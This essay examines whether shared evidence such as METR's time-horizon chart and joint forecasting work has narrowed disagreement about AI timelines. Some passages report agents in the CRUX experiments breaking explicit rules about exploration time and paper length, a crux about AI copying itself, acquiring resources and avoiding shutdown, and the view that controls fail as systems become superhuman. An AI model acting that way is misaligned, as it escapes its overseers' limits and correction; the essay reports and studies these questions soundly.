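A sceptic could say that opponents share the time horizon because it commits them to nothing. Readers can interpret "AI can do a week's work" differently, even though it sounds definite. One pictures a colleague out of a job, and another pictures a contractor with a clear list of instructions. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer's study of a natural history museum in Berkeley, describes this kind of sharing. Scientists, amateur collectors and trappers there worked with the same specimens for different purposes. They could work together because the specimens and records were flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognise.

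The horizon itself is specific enough that people can find mistakes in it, as METR did in its own curve-fitting, and calculate how far a forecast such as Greenblatt's missed.

The objection is much stronger against the inference from a horizon to a claim about the world. Eli Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder could lie anywhere from a month to over a thousand years, and a forecaster with a range that wide would not have to give up the argument even if the horizon grew for years. No horizon would count against "AI as Normal Technology" either, so both camps can accept every new measurement.

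METR's estimate for Anthropic is more exposed to the objection, because its range is wide and gets narrowed when others report it. AP (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That summary leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, and METR's comparison was with the average pace over 19 months, not the pace a year earlier. People who expect slow change can cite the low figure of 1.4 and the unnamed non-AI factor, while those who expect an explosion can cite the high figure of 2.9 and the missing pages.

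People can avoid this kind of vagueness by saying in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan did so in conversation with Cotra, but some of the evidence they discussed would have to come from inside AI companies, where evaluators need permission to see it and the companies decide what everyone else can read.

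## Whether shared measurements have reduced the disagreement

People who follow the same measurements might come to expect similar futures over time, or they might agree about each new result and still disagree about future ones. If shared measurements narrow the dispute, the camps' forecasts should have moved closer together since METR published its chart in March 2025. We can check this because enough forecasters have since given dates and explained their reasoning.

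### A workshop that found no near-term dispute

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, held a two-day workshop. There, Kapoor, the *AI 2027* author Thomas Larsen and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for a question about the next few years on which the two camps held strong, opposing views, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted the joint essay that Asterisk published on 12 November 2025, and both camps revised it until they were satisfied that it stated their views.

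Much of the essay depends on its definition of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps agree that AI is a normal technology until such systems exist, and that it would stop being one if they arrived within ten years. They disagree about whether strong AGI will arrive that soon. In the essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for its arrival of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require real-world feedback, which limits the pace of development, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

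The camps also agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other ways of controlling AI to help manage its effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

In late 2025, the two camps largely agreed about the next few years and disagreed about what would follow. But their agreement about the present was mostly about what AI can do in tests. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a guide published in AI as Normal Technology before the joint essay, found it remarkable how much people disagreed about things they could observe, such as how fast AI was spreading. The camps also disagreed about which questions were cruxes. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, considered recursive self-improvement central, but Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it because they think the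 main limits lie outside the technology.

### The promised metrics

The essay ended with a promise of further joint work on metrics to show which future was coming. No joint set of metrics seems to have followed. The nearest thing is CRUX, which *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes as a collaboration of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. The project gives agents long, messy real-world tasks, and people study a few attempts closely instead of scoring thousands automatically.

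In the first experiment, an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. It made two errors, and a person had to fix one of them. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result a month before announcing it, because such agents could flood the store with spam.

In the second experiment, agents tried to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also broke explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. The team repeated the test with a second model and different software and saw the same failures.

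These experiments examine what METR's chart leaves out, but one app and two papers can't establish a trend. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists 24 authors, none of whom wrote *AI 2027*, so the project isn't the joint measurement the essay promised. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate coding before it acquires good research judgment, so its authors could accept the results without giving up their forecast.

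### The joint predictions a year later

The essay made several predictions on behalf of both camps.

| Prediction in November 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could saturate most leading tests by 2027 or 2028 | On course, and early in mathematics |
| AI will not independently discover new science by early 2029 | Arguably already false in mathematics |
| Partial automation will speed up AI research, but not dramatically | Disputed since METR's assessment of Anthropic |
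| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Too early to check, but Kokotajlo no longer believes it |

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard mathematics, is a good check on the essay's first prediction, although the essay didn't name it. When Epoch AI introduced the test's hardest section in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Both camps expected results like this, so the score gives neither a reason to change its mind.

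The prediction about new science has fared worse. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

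Whether the prediction has failed depends on what "independently" and "science" mean, and the essay did not define them. People chose these problems, and Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Narayanan distinguished solving problems from choosing them before either proof appeared, so the distinction was not invented afterwards to defend the prediction. Still, few readers in November 2025 would have thought the prediction allowed for two of the most famous problems in mathematics being solved within about a year.

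In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about people who keep moving the milestone for AI. He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI could solve the kind of problems it now solves. Some of them now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and name something else that would impress them. The complaint is fair when people change the test after seeing the result, but less fair when the old milestone was a poor guide, as chess turned out to be.

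Both camps had read the same results and underestimated AI in mathematics, so their agreement in 2025 was not evidence that they were right.

### How the *AI 2027* authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 row was calculated by subtracting a year and a half, the amount by which the AI Futures Project later said the dates had moved.

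| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The dates moved later throughout 2025, although METR's measured horizons were growing quickly. Kokotajlo's reasons included a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt and a sense that events were running behind the scenario. Lifland cited corrections to their forecasting model and "downlift", apparently a reference to METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers. In November Lifland moved the date again because of early results from the new model. One of these reasons was a published measurement, but most came from changing the model or talking to other forecasters.

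The joint essay appeared when the *AI 2027* team's forecast dates were close to the latest they had been. The team agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and seven months earlier Kokotajlo's median had been 2028. Part of the agreement therefore came from the essay's timing.

The clearest case of METR's chart changing a forecast came in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. It cited the faster trend in TH1.1 and the long horizons of new models, and called the trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting automated coding. It also cited the popularity of coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

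AI Futures Project also checks its own scenario against events. In February it judged that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August it raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%. Its largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor found Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society, and Kokotajlo conceded the point. These errors lend some support to the normal-technology view that effects are harder to predict than capabilities.

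#### The jump in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues brought their predicted dates forward much further. The biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, published five days earlier. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put only a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The forecasters now all expect one in 2027, and give AI that can automate all office work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

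They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, there had been less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then tried several ways of forecasting from the new evidence.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
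| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first method resembles ordinary learning from evidence because it discards simulations that don't match what happened. But when a model gave an observation less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, and the few remaining simulations share its mistakes. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to have a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later.

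None of the other methods in the table extends METR's time horizon. Most of the evidence comes from one company, and much of it is private or based on what staff say about their own productivity. The agreement between the methods is therefore weaker support than agreement between five separate sources would be. These forecasters shifted their forecasts by a year and a half in April in response to the chart, and by more in November in response to a report with most of its best evidence removed.

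### Who else changed their minds, and who did not

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He cites METR's assessment and figures from the companies. At OpenAI, for example, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over one summer.

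Mathematics was an especially important reason. Patel argues that the abilities behind the recent proofs matter even more in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a conjecture is true as well as settle it, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works. Persistence and a talent for connecting known ideas could therefore achieve a lot in AI research. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. A friend who works in AI thinks researchers could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredient was already known.

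Anyone with the right software can check a formal proof, so the mathematics is better shared evidence than METR's chart. But extending it to AI research relies on an analogy, which sceptics can reject even if they accept every proof. A proof passes or fails at once, while testing a training method may take weeks and many chips.

Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI more capable than any human expert will arrive before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at about 20%. Erdil traces the difference to the idea that better AI could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data, enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it more than a 10% to 20% chance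 over the next three years.

Comparing median dates makes these two look further apart than they are. Someone who gives the event a 20% chance by 2029, and slightly under three percentage points more for each year after that, has a median of 2040. Someone who gives it more than a 50% chance by 2029 has a median before then. A difference of a little over 30 points in the probability for 2029 can therefore separate the medians by more than a decade. The comparison is inexact because the two milestones aren't quite the same.

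Erdil's date has moved too. In April 2025 the same podcast described Erdil and a colleague as expecting 2045 or later, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Both forecasts are now earlier, and the gap between them has shrunk from about 17 years to about 13. But Kokotajlo's date has gone from three years away to about one, and Erdil's from twenty to fourteen, so Erdil now expects to wait about 14 times as long as Kokotajlo, up from about seven times in 2025. Whether they have converged depends on whether the gap is measured in years or as a ratio of waiting times.

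In September 2026, Narayanan accepted data that Anthropic had published but rejected what people inferred from it. The data came from a chart on which Claude led 26% of the company's research work. Narayanan thanked Anthropic for its openness and argued that people were conflating handing a task to AI, automating that task, and automating the whole process. He said neither kind of automation guarantees faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. He expects people to keep the work that is hard to specify, so that even complete automation of tasks would cause no sudden change.

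Narayanan also set aside the CRUX results on agents' poor judgment, because AI might overcome those weaknesses soon. His argument therefore doesn't depend on current models' failures, and a better score would not refute it. In an assessment published about six weeks later, METR reported faster progress along with the automation. This finding bears on one of Narayanan's distinctions but doesn't settle the later steps.

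Some people who already expected fast progress were unimpressed by the sudden changes of mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, asks why anyone needed a few people from METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. One answer is that people had better reason to trust METR than companies describing their own progress. Mowshowitz also now expects faster progress than before, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and worries that others are overreacting.

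The two original camps' forecasts were further apart in November 2026 than when they wrote their joint essay. Shared evidence mainly changed the views of people who already thought that AI's ability to do research would determine the pace of everything else. Positions on policy have shifted somewhat. Narayanan now thinks it would be better to regulate closed loops, in which AI improves itself without people, than to limit computing power. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down before such a loop begins. The two sides still disagree about how soon a loop could begin and what it would lead to.

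### An experiment in changing minds

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute reported on its attempt to resolve this kind of disagreement directly. The study had 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group were experts who thought AI might well cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly drastic loss, by 2100. The sceptical group were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

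Over about two months in 2023, participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and revised their forecasts. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute found no sign that the groups had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other. Different expectations about the years before 2030 explained little of the gap, while different expectations about the longer run and different views of how the world generally works explained more.

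The groups also searched for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether a trusted evaluator, such as METR, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups' forecasts.

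Good cruxes are rare for an arithmetic reason. A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they would hold after each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose both groups think a yes and a no are equally likely. The concerned group, now at 20%, would move to 30% after a yes and 10% after a no. The sceptics, now at 0.12%, would move to 0.2% and 0.04% respectively. The gap between the groups would become 29.8 points after a yes or 9.96 points after a no, which averages to 19.88 points, the same as the gap today.

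When both sides assign the same probabilities to the possible answers to a question, a particular answer may bring them closer, but on average they should expect no narrowing. A question is a useful crux only if they expect different answers. The 2025 workshop found no strong near-term disagreement, so there is little reason to expect the next few years to settle the argument.

The groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about how soon such outcomes would occur.

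#### Forecasters' records

The dispute also can't yet be settled by trusting whichever group predicts the near future better. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked forecasts from 2022 and found no clear relationship between people's accuracy across all the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long run. On one question, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so that July, so both groups had badly underestimated it, though the experts did somewhat better.

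The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. In the first results, from late 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the million-dollar problems by 2040. AI did so within about a year. This suggests that the experts expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, though it doesn't refute their forecast, since a 60% chance by 2040 doesn't rule out 2026.

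### The convergence theorem and its missing timetable

The hope that shared data will bring people together has a mathematical basis. In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two people who start with different beliefs will, under certain conditions, end up making the same forecasts. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the two people assign to events, and let x₁ to xₙ be the observations they have both seen. The largest disagreement they could still have about any future event A is

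dₙ = max over A of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

The theorem states that dₙ shrinks to zero as n grows, with probability one. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, a limit that the differences may approach without reaching.)

For the theorem to apply, both people must see the same observations and revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Neither may give zero probability to something the other thinks possible, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. The theorem also covers only events that eventually show up in the observations.

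The AI debate meets these conditions imperfectly. METR's team saw evidence about Anthropic that other forecasters could not see. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, which comes close to giving it zero probability. They concede, however, that their whole thesis might be wrong. They also argue that people may not know whether anyone has built AGI even after the fact. If so, no observations would settle that question.

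Even if the debate met every condition, the theorem could not be used to predict when the two groups would agree, because it describes what happens after an unlimited number of observations. The gap can also widen before it closes. The next table starts from the final medians in the adversarial collaboration, 20% and 0.12%. It assumes both groups see the same evidence and agree on how much more likely that evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming.

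| How strongly the evidence points to catastrophe | Concerned group | Sceptics | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten to one against | 2.4% | 0.01% | 2.4 |
| No evidence | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Ten to one in favour | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| A hundred to one in favour | 96% | 11% | 85 |
| A thousand to one in favour | 99.6% | 55% | 45 |
| Ten thousand to one in favour | 99.96% | 92% | 8 |

Reassuring evidence would bring the groups together quickly, but alarming evidence would drive them apart for a long time, even though both were reasoning correctly and agreed about every fact. A wider gap after a year of striking results is therefore not a sign that one side is ignoring the evidence.

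Evidence can also accumulate without reducing the disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo's and Erdil's accounts predict the same measurements until AI has fully automated AI research. Until then, every new point on METR's chart would be equally likely on both accounts, so Kokotajlo and Erdil would stay where they are, one above 50% and the other at 20%, however many points METR added. Their estimates would begin to converge only when the accounts started to predict different measurements.

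Erdil's predictions for 2027 would not distinguish his view from Kokotajlo's if they came true. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, and Kokotajlo would expect at least as much. A superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 would distinguish their views, because Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not and Erdil is much more doubtful. But since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have applied only if development goes as fast as is technically possible. If companies or governments deliberately slow it down, as the forecasters hope, the year could end without a result that either side has to accept.
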